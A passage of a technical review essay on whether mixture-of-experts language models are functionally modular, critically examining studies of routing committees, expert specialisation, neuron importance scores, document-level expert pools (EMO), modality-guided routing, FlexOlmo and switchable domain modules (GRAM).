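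The committees are small partly because of how they are defined. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranks first in all nine domains. No other expert can beat it on either figure, and it beats all of them on average rank, so it is the committee's only member however heavily the router uses the runner-up. A better measure of sharing is the overlap between the top-$k$ lists of two domains, which Wang, Xu and colleagues compute by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average is 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so an average of 0.87 means that most pairs of domains have identical lists or differ by one expert.

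The overlap is striking, but the last token of a multiple-choice question is an odd place to look for subject specialists. Such prompts often end in the same words whatever the subject, and the model is about to output a letter, so it would be surprising if routing varied much there. A committee may also persist despite load balancing because the balancing loss acts on all the tokens in a training batch. An expert can therefore dominate one kind of position, such as the last token, and still have an average load overall.

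Wang, Xu and colleagues partly address this problem by repeating the analysis on web text in ten languages, grouped into four "domains" by region. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight. In the 14 layers with published lists for both tests, only 8 of the 28 members of the web-text committees also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but most members change with the text, so these are hardly standing committees. The results support the claim that routing is concentrated within a given type of text, but they are much weaker evidence for a fixed core used for every type.

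Wang, Xu and colleagues got more dramatic results by silencing the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaling the remaining weights. The full model answered 39% of the MMLU questions correctly and gave no answer to 3%. Without the committee of layer 10, which is a single expert, it answered 9% correctly. Without the committee of the last layer, it answered 3% correctly, 59% wrongly and the rest not at all. About one in twenty of the answers it gave were therefore correct, whereas random guessing among four options would get about one in four right. The model had evidently lost more than knowledge, and perhaps could no longer produce answers in a usable form. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with silencing other equally busy experts, so the results can't show that committee membership explains the drop in accuracy.

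Even taken at face value, this result shows only that the committee is necessary, not that it is selective for any subject, as one would expect of a part that all subjects share. Word-level routing fits this reading. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" went to the same committee members across several domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were scattered over many experts. The committee would then be another shared component, like the attention weights, and researchers would have to look for modules among the other experts, which together hold more than half of the routing weight in most layers.

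### Similar vectors get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation of why routing would or wouldn't follow subjects. Because the router is a matrix, the difference between the scores of two tokens is the matrix applied to the difference between their vectors:

$$W_r x_i - W_r x_j = W_r (x_i - x_j).$$

A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a fixed factor, called the matrix's norm, so two vectors that lie close together must have similar scores.

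Real token vectors don't vary equally in all directions, and this allows a sharper version. Collect many vectors from real text and find the directions that account for most of their combined size. Let $\Pi$ be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector along those directions. The difference $d = x_i - x_j$ then splits into $\Pi d$ and a remainder $(I - \Pi)d$. Multiplying both parts by $W_r$ and applying the triangle inequality gives

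$$\|W_r x_i - W_r x_j\| \le \|W_r \Pi\| \, \|\Pi (x_i - x_j)\| + \|W_r (I - \Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|.$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the router lines up with the main directions of the data, and the second measures how far apart the two tokens are along those directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, keeping 1,200 of the 2,048 directions makes the last term almost zero. But the actual differences in score fell far below the bound, so the measurements matter more than the inequality. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared all pairs of tokens from 16 passages of web text in the middle layers of five MoE models. Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different vectors.

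The paper's abstract calls similarity between vectors "both necessary and sufficient" for similarity in expert use, but it is not necessary, because two tokens can have very different vectors and still go to the same experts. OLMoE's router has 64 rows and its vectors have 2,048 entries, so a vector can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any expert's score.

Sufficiency also needs a qualification, because the router turns continuous scores into a hard choice. If the lowest-scoring chosen expert leads the next one by a margin $m$, the chosen set is certain to stay the same only when the score vector moves by less than $m/\sqrt{2}$, and $m$ can be tiny. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 main directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Similar vectors share their leading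 experts fairly reliably, but their lower-ranked ones much less so.

The argument implies less for modularity than the word "myth" suggests, because the derivation makes no reference to meaning and so can't exclude a division by meaning. If training placed all legal text in one region of the space and all biology in another, the same linear router could give each its own experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found something like this at a coarse scale when they compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 mathematical ones. Pairs of passages from different collections had less similar vectors than pairs from the same collection, and less similar vectors tended to go with less similar expert use. The same mechanism would explain why routers separate images from text so readily, provided that patches and words lie far apart in the space. According to this argument, then, whether experts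 divide by meaning depends on how the vectors are arranged, which researchers don't understand well either.

There is one result about training that does bear on whether experts should follow subjects. Suppose the vectors in a batch have the form $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a part that they all share and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. When the scores are small, the softmax over $N$ experts is nearly linear, so averaging it over the batch cancels the $\xi_i$. A simplified balancing loss, the squared distance of the average probabilities from $1/N$ each, then reduces to

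$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \left\| W_r \mu - \overline{W_r \mu}\,\mathbf{1} \right\|^2,$$

where $\overline{W_r \mu}$ is the average score that $\mu$ produces over the experts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The loss vanishes when $\mu$ raises every expert's score by the same amount, which has no effect on the ranking. Load balancing therefore trains the router to disregard whatever the whole batch has in common. If the loss acts on small batches, each about a single topic, the common part may well be the topic.

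Released models offer suggestive evidence for this. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a balancing loss, the router gives little weight to the main shared direction in later layers. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without the loss, don't show this pattern. But they also used a different optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

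Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then give three cases in which routing defies intuition. In the first, they fed three MoE models solutions by 60 language models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing, then compared these sets. Solutions to the same problem by two different language models shared about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to two different problems by one language model. So a language model's writing style affected routing about as much as the problem did. But all the texts were competition mathematics, so an expert for mathematics should be active on all of them. The result is evidence against experts for particular problems, which hardly anyone expected to exist.

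In the second case, a model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in each related pair. For some pairs, the experts it used to write the answers then differed sharply, in a way that the prompts didn't predict.

The third case, GPT-OSS-20B, shows the same difference in a more extreme form. Its later layers used almost identical experts to read a hard exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single paragraph, raised the error on prompts by less than 10% across four topics. But the removed experts mattered a great deal once the model's answers were included. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that late layers represent the coming output more than the input, and that GPT-OSS begins its answers in a fixed way. This is also a reason for caution about the standing committee, because the evidence for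 it comes from the last token before the answer.

### One expert, many unrelated features

An expert could be specialised and still look like a generalist if its specialities are unrelated. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde call this superposed specialisation in *RouterInterp* (2026). The name extends the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

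Proponents of this view argue that a text corpus contains far more fine-grained categories, such as anatomy, drug names or a certain grammatical construction, than a layer has experts, so each expert must serve many categories. The categories that share an expert are related under domain specialisation, where a medical expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery, but unrelated under superposed specialisation.

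Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect the second arrangement. Categories that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also send related tokens to different experts, because when a batch covers few subjects, the router can load all the experts evenly only by splitting each subject among many of them. This second reason resembles the result about shared directions above, and it also depends on small batches. OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which presumably covered many subjects, so it isn't clear that the second reason applies there.

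For the test, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally represents one concept. The dictionary for GPT-OSS-20B has 131,072 features, while each layer of the model has 32 experts, a ratio of 4,096 to 1. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would change whether the router selects that expert, and they took the 20 most influential features. They assigned each feature to at most one expert. A language model then described the features, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

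The statistic is the number of groups that an expert's 20 features fall into. A single coherent domain would give 1. If the features were random and the groups equally large, the expected number would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

The experts averaged 11.3 groups in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE at the deepest layer tested in each model. Some combinations are odd. One expert responded to both instructions for the C compiler and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

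Lasy and colleagues take this as support for superposed specialisation, and it rules out the idea that a typical expert serves one narrow topic. But a value of 1 is a very demanding standard for domain specialisation, because with 50 groups a good medical expert might have features under anatomy, drugs, hospitals and statistics. The observed values are also about a third of the way from the random figure towards 1, which is further from random than the paper's word "slightly" suggests. And letting each feature count for only one expert may increase the scatter. If several experts respond to similar medical features, they count for only one, and the other experts' lists fill up with something else. The experts look like loose mixtures of features with some common theme.

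Some experts seem tied to a language, to code or to the refusal of harmful requests. Lasy and colleagues reply that such findings show only that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else. This is a fair point about how to label the expert, but it matters less for whether the expert can be removed, which depends on how much performance on other tasks would drop. Lasy and colleagues also note that a token's path depends on a combination of experts, and that combinations might be easier to interpret than individual experts.

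### The same subject, the same neurons

The sceptics accept that routing contains some information about subjects, but dispute that this makes the experts specialists. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, by Olson and colleagues (2025), for the finding that routing aligns only weakly with categories people recognise, but a weak alignment is still detectable. Their own procedure also admitted only domains with distinctive routing.

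Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, give a more substantial reply by looking inside the experts. Each expert has several hundred to about 1,500 neurons. Neuron $i$ of expert $e$ has an activation $a_i^e(t)$ on token $t$, and it adds a fixed vector $w_i^e$ to the output in proportion to that activation. The router's weight $p^e(t)$ scales the whole expert, and is zero when the router doesn't select it. So the neuron contributes $p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\,w_i^e$, and its importance for the texts $D_d$ of a domain $d$ is

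$$I_i^e(D_d) = \left( \sum_{t \in D_d} \left[ p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t) \right]^2 \right)^{1/2} \left\| w_i^e \right\|.$$

Zhou and colleagues call this score Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling, or RAMP. For example, the router might select a neuron's expert for two tokens, with weights 0.5 and 0.25, and the neuron's activations on those tokens might be 4 and 6. Multiplying each activation by its routing weight gives 2 and 1.5, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.5. If $w_i^e$ has length 0.2, the neuron's importance is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron scores highly if it contributes a lot to the output on that domain's text, either because it activates strongly or because the router often selects its expert.

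They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each supplied one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code supplied free text only. Each group had 128 documents, split into two halves. For each half, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer regardless of expert, which is 6,144 of 98,304 per layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the percentage of neurons that two such sets share. Random sets would share about 6%.

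| Model | Same domain, different documents | Different domains | Different domains, ceiling if only routing mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 48.5 |
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 39.9 |

The neurons selected using new documents from the same domain are 58–74% the same, compared with 15–24% for documents from another domain. This may only repeat what was already known about routing, because the busiest tenth of the experts hold 42–74% of a domain's selected neurons. If both halves of the mathematical text go to the same few experts, the two sets will share many neurons even if the choice within each expert is random.

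To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues held fixed how many neurons each expert supplies and computed the overlap that random choice within experts would produce. If an expert has $n$ neurons and supplies $c_e$ of them to one set and $c'_e$ to the other, random draws share $c_e c'_e / n$ on average. An expert with 768 neurons that supplies 300 to each set would contribute about 117 shared neurons by chance. Summing over experts and dividing by the size of a set, $K$, gives the baseline

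$$O_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_e \frac{c_e\, c'_e}{n}.$$

The baseline is 37.7% for Qwen3, compared with an observed overlap of 66.1%, and 17.7% for Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 57.8%. The observed overlap was higher than the baseline in every layer and domain, by an average of 22 to 40 percentage points depending on the model. Agreement in expert selection therefore explains only part of the overlap.

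This baseline alone wouldn't establish that the neurons respond to the domain, because some neurons may write strongly on any text that reaches them and would appear in both halves regardless of subject. The last column of the table shows the overlap two domains would have if neurons within an expert kept the same order of importance in every domain, so that the domains could differ only in how many neurons each expert supplies. The actual overlap between domains is well below this ceiling in all six models. Sampling noise lowers the actual overlap somewhat, but it also affects the same-domain comparison, where the overlap is much higher. So different domains use partly different neurons even inside an expert that they share.

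Differences in vocabulary don't explain the pattern either. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that appear in every group of text. The gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was still 74% to 91% as large, so the same common token engages different neurons in a medical text than in a mathematical one.

The neurons identified for a domain depend partly on the format of the text. Free text and multiple-choice questions about the same area shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. A set of "medical" neurons is therefore partly specific to medical exam questions or to medical prose, which makes it harder to isolate neurons for medical knowledge itself. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small networks, where the location of the inputs and outputs mattered more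 than the operation.

RAMP also measures how much a neuron contributes, which isn't the same as whether the model needs it. A partial check is to silence the top 10% of neurons for open-ended chat and test the models on WinoGrande, where they must choose which of two readings of a sentence makes sense. In Qwen3, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 51.4%, about chance, whereas removing an equal number of low-scoring neurons left it at 71.6%. In Qwen3.5, it fell only from 75.1% to 72.1%. These results suggest that some models need the high-scoring neurons. Showing that they are needed only for certain skills would require other skills to survive the same removal, which is unlikely when the sets of neurons for different domains partly overlap.

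### No modules, or different boundaries

The case against experts as subject specialists is convincing for text, because committees of experts carry a large share of the routing weight across subjects and typical experts respond to unrelated features. There is much weaker support for ruling out modules of any kind, since none of the three sceptical works tests for them directly. As with the two invented networks, a routing chart alone can't show whether a network has modules.

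Zhou and colleagues' results favour the alternative, that functional boundaries exist but run through the experts rather than between them. For each domain, they identified the neurons that belong only to that domain's set. They then selected the experts that hold more of these neurons than expected, given how many exclusive neurons each expert holds across all domains. In Qwen3, about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer qualify for a given domain, and they hold 83% of its exclusive neurons. These experts receive 40% of the routing on fresh text from the domain, compared with 14% on text from other domains. They are clearly associated with the domain, but 60% of its routing goes to other experts, and they also process text from other domains. In Qwen1.5-MoE the preference is barely visible, at 27% against 23%.

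Expert boundaries may even be a poor guide to how a model's organisation develops. Zhou and colleagues compared OLMoE's first and last pre-training checkpoints and found that the two rankings of neurons by importance had a correlation of only 0.34. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was 0.99 for the ranking of experts and 0.94 for the ranking of neurons. Someone who tracked only the experts would have concluded that the division of labour settled much earlier than it did.

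The most defensible position is that subject modules in ordinary MoE models, if they exist, aren't experts. Whether they exist is still open, because activity on medical text shows that a set of neurons has a specialised use, but is only partial evidence that those neurons are necessary for processing it. An engineer can save memory by not loading an expert, but leaving out a scattered fraction of the neurons in every expert saves little unless the software supports it. If the modules span several experts, then the division into experts didn't create them, and a dense model could have the same modules without a router.

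## The view that modularity has to be trained in

Ordinary training doesn't reward an MoE model for aligning its functional boundaries with the boundaries between experts, so it would be a coincidence if they lined up. Proponents of the third view conclude that designers have to change the training. In *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, an invited talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Sewon Min argues that MoE models have a modular design but are not functionally modular. She means that a user can't run a subset of the experts alone for one domain, so her criterion is sufficiency. She proposes a remedy called ModMoE. Its description closely matches that of EMO, which Wang and colleagues, including Min, published in May 2026, so the two are probably the same method.

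### One pool of experts per document

The tokens of one document usually belong to one domain, and EMO relies on this. A court ruling, for example, is about law from start to finish. Training data already mark where each document begins and ends, so the method needs no subject labels.

The router first scores every token in the usual way, which gives token $t$ a set of probabilities $p_t$ over the $n_r$ routed experts. EMO averages these over all $T$ tokens of the document, and the $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool:

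$$\mathcal{D} = \operatorname{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right).$$

Every token must then choose its $k$ experts from that pool. Experts outside it get probability zero, and those inside are rescaled to sum to one:

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Suppose a layer has four routed experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two. A document has three tokens, with router probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are 0.30, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.20, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Without the pool, the third token would have gone to expert 4. Its rescaled probabilities within the pool are 0.75 and 0.25, so it goes to expert 1, which learns from it instead. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn from the same kinds of text.

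The average includes tokens that come later in the document, so the pool can't be computed while the model is generating text. At inference, the router instead chooses from either a fixed subset of experts or all of them.

The pool size $d$ sets how strict the constraint is. If $d = k$, all tokens in a document use the same experts, and if $d = n_r$, the model is an ordinary MoE. Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed pool of 32, but the model adapted to that size, scoring 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6% with all 128. They then drew $d$ at random between $k$ and $n_r$ for each document, and the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128. With 127 routed experts and $k = 8$, only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer, so most of the training is under a fairly loose constraint.

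Load balancing conflicts with the pools if the balancing loss covers too few documents. In the usual implementation, each processor computes the loss on its own share of the batch, which may be a handful of documents. Two documents with pools of 32 can reach at most 64 of the 127 routed experts, so the loss pushes each document's tokens to spread across more experts. The earlier result about shared directions predicts the same conflict.

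Wang and colleagues therefore count each expert's traffic across all processors combined, a method already used to train Qwen3. A document can then use only a few experts, as long as other documents use different ones. With separate counts for each processor, training was unstable.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them on each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. Wang and colleagues trained it on one trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate. They also trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

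To test sufficiency, they took 16 subject areas from MMLU, 13 from its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For each area they ran some example questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average router probability, and kept only the top-ranked ones. The table shows accuracy in percent without further training. The last column is for a standard MoE trained with document pools only during the final 50 billion tokens.

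| Experts kept, of 128 | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Pools added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and about 3 when it keeps an eighth. The standard MoE loses about 10 and 15 points. A fall of 15 points would leave it near 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. EMO's losses are also larger than they look, because the full model scores only 17.8 points above guessing on MMLU and the 16-expert subset loses 2.9 of those points, about a sixth. EMO still loses far less than the standard MoE, although the two models have identical parts.

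Poor selection of experts doesn't explain the standard model's failure. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Easy-EP, a selection method that takes more compute. It helped the standard model when many experts remained, but accuracy still fell sharply as the subset shrank. For EMO, the two methods gave similar results, while accuracy with random subsets soon dropped to chance. One example question was enough to find a good subset, although each example came with five or eight worked demonstrations.

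The models' answers also differ in kind. In one GSM8K question, Harry slept 9 hours and James slept two thirds as long, and the task is to find how much longer Harry slept. The standard model repeated "2005" with eight experts, and with 32 it subtracted 2 from 9 and answered 7. EMO with eight experts found the correct answer, 3. With only eight experts left, every token uses all of them, so the router no longer selects which ones to use. Both models got another of the published examples wrong at every size.

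These tests establish sufficiency much better than selective necessity, which would require removing a domain's experts and testing what remains.

Wang and colleagues also left the "other" category of both tests out of their averages, because its miscellaneous questions don't form a domain. In models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than small models trained from scratch. They read this as a sign that abilities are localised, since no small group of experts should then cover miscellaneous questions. That reading is reasonable, but leaving the category out means that the losses of 1 and 3 points apply only to tasks with a recognisable subject.

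The last column of the table is evidence about when modularity has to be trained in. The model that got document pools only in the last 5% of training lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16, which is worse than EMO but far better than the standard MoE. Training with document pools from scratch gives the best result, but developers may not need to start again to get much of the benefit.

### What the groups have in common

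Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. A language model then described each cluster. The standard MoE's clusters included "prepositions", "definite articles" and "proper names", and the tokens of one document were scattered across many clusters. EMO's clusters included health and wellness, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and books, and most of a document's tokens fell in the same cluster.

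Part of this contrast follows from the constraint. EMO makes all the tokens of a document share a pool, so they would tend to cluster together even if the pools had nothing to do with subject. The clustering of different documents on the same subject is more informative, because the training data had no subject labels.

In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues tested this on 20 million web documents already labeled with 24 domains. They averaged the router's probabilities over each domain and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of domains, which is 1 if both use the experts in the same proportions. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard MoE and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. In EMO, related domains were also more similar than unrelated ones.

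One EMO cluster holds only the first tokens of documents, where the model has no context to indicate a subject. By the second token, routing has usually settled into a pattern that lasts for the rest of the document. Wang and colleagues suggest that this regularity could let people monitor a model by tracking which experts it uses.

### The cost to the whole model

Both Min's talk and the EMO paper claim that modularity doesn't reduce overall performance. The paper's results for the full models, at two training lengths, don't quite support this.

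| Test | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion | Standard, 1 trillion | EMO, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with generated answers | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

In both pairs of models, EMO scores higher on MMLU and lower on the other four. On GSM8K it scores 12.0 against 13.9, a relative loss of 14%, but the gap is only about 25 of some 1,300 questions and could be chance. The 1.8-point gap on generated answers is harder to attribute to chance, because it is an average over five tests with tens of thousands of questions and appears at both lengths of training. With one training run per model, we can't tell how much of these differences comes from the method. Most likely, the method lowers scores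 by a point or two, which is small compared with what it gains when experts are removed.

An earlier attempt at the same goal did less well. ModuleFormer (2023) trained a router to maximise the mutual information between tokens and experts,

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $p_i$ is the router's distribution for token $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ tokens. The value is high when the router chooses confidently for each token and still uses all the experts overall. LIMoE's two extra losses combine much the same entropies, separately for each modality.

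According to Wang and colleagues, ModuleFormer's developers compared it only with dense models. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard MoE and degraded badly with fewer than 40% of the experts. They are a rival team, though they say their results agree with ModuleFormer's published ones. A possible reason for the poor results is that the formula doesn't specify which tokens belong together, so a router can satisfy it by giving prepositions to one expert and proper names to another. EMO adds this information.

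### Fixed experts for images and text

Designers of a multimodal model could use a more obvious grouping, assigning some experts to images and others to text. Bo, Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs* (2026). They built image-and-text models from four MoE language models and tested them on ten multimodal and six text-only benchmarks. The table shows the average change relative to an ordinary learned router.

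| Routing | Multimodal tests | Text-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert fixed to one modality | −4.4% | −22.2% |
| Some experts fixed, some open to both (MoIIE) | −3.1% | −17.4% |
| SMoES, scores from attention | +1.0% | +4.4% |
| SMoES, scores from token statistics | +0.9% | +4.1% |

Fixed assignment does very badly in this experiment, but much of the damage is probably due to converting a finished model. The language models' experts had all been trained on text already, so reserving some for images took away experts that the models used for text. In the model built from DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer, text-only performance fell by 26.2% when 32 experts were reserved for images and by 14.5% when 16 were.

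Designs that separate the modalities from the start have done better. Mustafa and colleagues found that separate pools of experts for each modality matched LIMoE's learned division, and Tong and colleagues improved their model by giving text and images separate feed-forward networks. So fixed modality experts seem workable, but not when they are added late to a language model.

SMoES, the method Bo and colleagues propose, gives each token a modality score between 0 and 1 at every layer. A word starts as pure text. If it attends to image patches, it takes on part of their score in proportion to the attention, so by a late layer it may count as partly visual. The alternative version fits one bell-shaped distribution to the text vectors and another to the image vectors in each layer, and scores each token by which distribution fits it better.

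SMoES then sorts the experts by how much of their traffic is text and cuts the list into eight groups. Training maximises the mutual information between a token's modality score $m$ and the group $B$ that it goes to:

$$I(M;B) = \sum_{m}\sum_{B} P(m,B)\log\frac{P(m,B)}{P(m)\,P(B)}.$$

This is ModuleFormer's idea with modality in place of token identity. Load balancing acts only within each group, so it no longer pushes each modality to spread over all the experts. In the DeepSeekMoE-based model, the grouping and its looser balancing alone raised the overall average by 1.7%, about half of the 3.5% gain reached after adding the mutual-information term with attention scores.

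Bo and colleagues average relative changes, which gives low-scoring tests a lot of weight. The DeepSeekMoE-based model starts at 10.5% on GSM8K, so a one-point change there moves the text-only average by 1.6%. This makes the text gains of around 4% less impressive, and the 1% gains on multimodal tests are small.

Their measure of specialisation equals the average absolute value of Tong and colleagues' score $S$. It is 0 if every expert takes equal shares of text and images, and 1 if no expert takes both. With ordinary routing, the DeepSeekMoE-based model reached only 0.18, which corresponds to an expert taking a share of one modality about 1.4 times as large as its share of the other. This supports the suspicion that a model converted from a language model separates the modalities less than one trained on both from the start. SMoES raised the figure to 0.44 or 0.49. When Bo and colleagues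 used fixed labels instead of gradual scores in the same objective, specialisation rose to 0.90, but average performance fell slightly below that of ordinary routing.

Modality guidance also lets engineers keep experts with similar traffic on the same device. Bo and colleagues report 56% less communication between devices and 12% higher throughput. None of these results tests whether the groups are necessary or sufficient for any function, so they show that SMoES makes the use of experts more specialised, but not that it makes the model modular.

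### Experts trained on separate datasets

The most direct way to give an expert its own domain is to train it only on that domain. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) did this for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. The method starts with a dense model of 7 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner copies the public model's feed-forward network to make an MoE with two identical experts. The owner then freezes one expert and the attention weights, and trains the other expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data.

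Every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen module, so the experts work together later even though they were never trained together. In an early comparison with four experts, the model averaged 46.7 across the tests with this step and 38.8 without it.

The router needs the same treatment. Each expert's row in the router's matrix starts as the average embedding of some of its documents and then learns to compete with the public expert's row. Merging the model means stacking the rows. Two private experts never compete during training, so Shi and colleagues add a negative bias $b_i$ that makes each private expert harder to select:

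$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x.$$

The final model combines the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It uses four of the eight on each token. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. In their full evaluation, however, the average rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a smaller but still large gain of 24%. In the four-expert comparison, which added a little router training on public data, the merged model scored 47.8. An ordinary MoE with unrestricted access to the same data scored 51.5 with twice the computing power, and 46.3 with equal computing power and half the data.

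Removing an expert from FlexOlmo removes all influence of its dataset, because no other part of the model learned from that data. This guarantee is stronger than EMO's, but it doesn't extend to removing skills. The educational-text expert alone scored 13.6 on mathematics, compared with 8.2 for the public model, so mathematical ability isn't confined to the mathematics data.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed, as selective necessity requires. But news was an easy case, because the public model already scored 76.0 on it and the merged model 80.7, so adding or removing the expert could make little difference. Mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, would have been a more demanding test.

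Wang and colleagues object to fixed domains because they need labels, which are expensive and often ambiguous, and because they restrict what the model learns and where people can use it. FlexOlmo's designers had a reason to accept these drawbacks, since the boundaries between owners' datasets exist whether or not they suit the model.

### Modules that can be switched off

Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from which data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use it to isolate knowledge that is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others, such as virology. In their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), each layer has a large core network $E_1$ that runs on every token and a small extra module for each sensitive domain. There is no learned router. The layer's output is

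$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the core and the virology module both run on each batch of virology text. The batch always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared parts only some of the time (half, in the main experiment). A general batch always updates the core, and one time in five a randomly chosen module also runs and is updated. This trains the core to work with or without the modules. To withhold virology from a user, the developer switches that module off.

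GRAM has separable functions but is barely sparse, because its core does most of the computation on every token and each module is a tenth of the core's width. A hash layer, by contrast, is very sparse, but there is no reason to expect it to be modular.

Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with data filtering, which means training a separate model without the unwanted data. Their measure, the compute ratio, is how far through its training an ordinary model was when it had the same prediction error. If a model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, its ratio is 0.60.

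They first used children's stories on 48 topics, with separate modules for four of the topics. On topics whose module was switched on, GRAM scored 0.95 and filtered models scored 0.96. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 on those stories, while a model that had never seen one scored 0.65. Neither score is near zero, because a model can predict much of any story from general English. Switching off a module can at best reduce the model's performance to what it could have learned from the rest of the training data.

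A model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp gave similar results. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the removed domain. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt, a method for making a finished model forget, lost most of its effect.

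In the results so far, LoRA, which trains small add-on weights for each domain on top of a filtered model, did as well as GRAM. But with all four domains switched on at once, LoRA's performance got worse, while GRAM's held steady even though it had never trained in that configuration.

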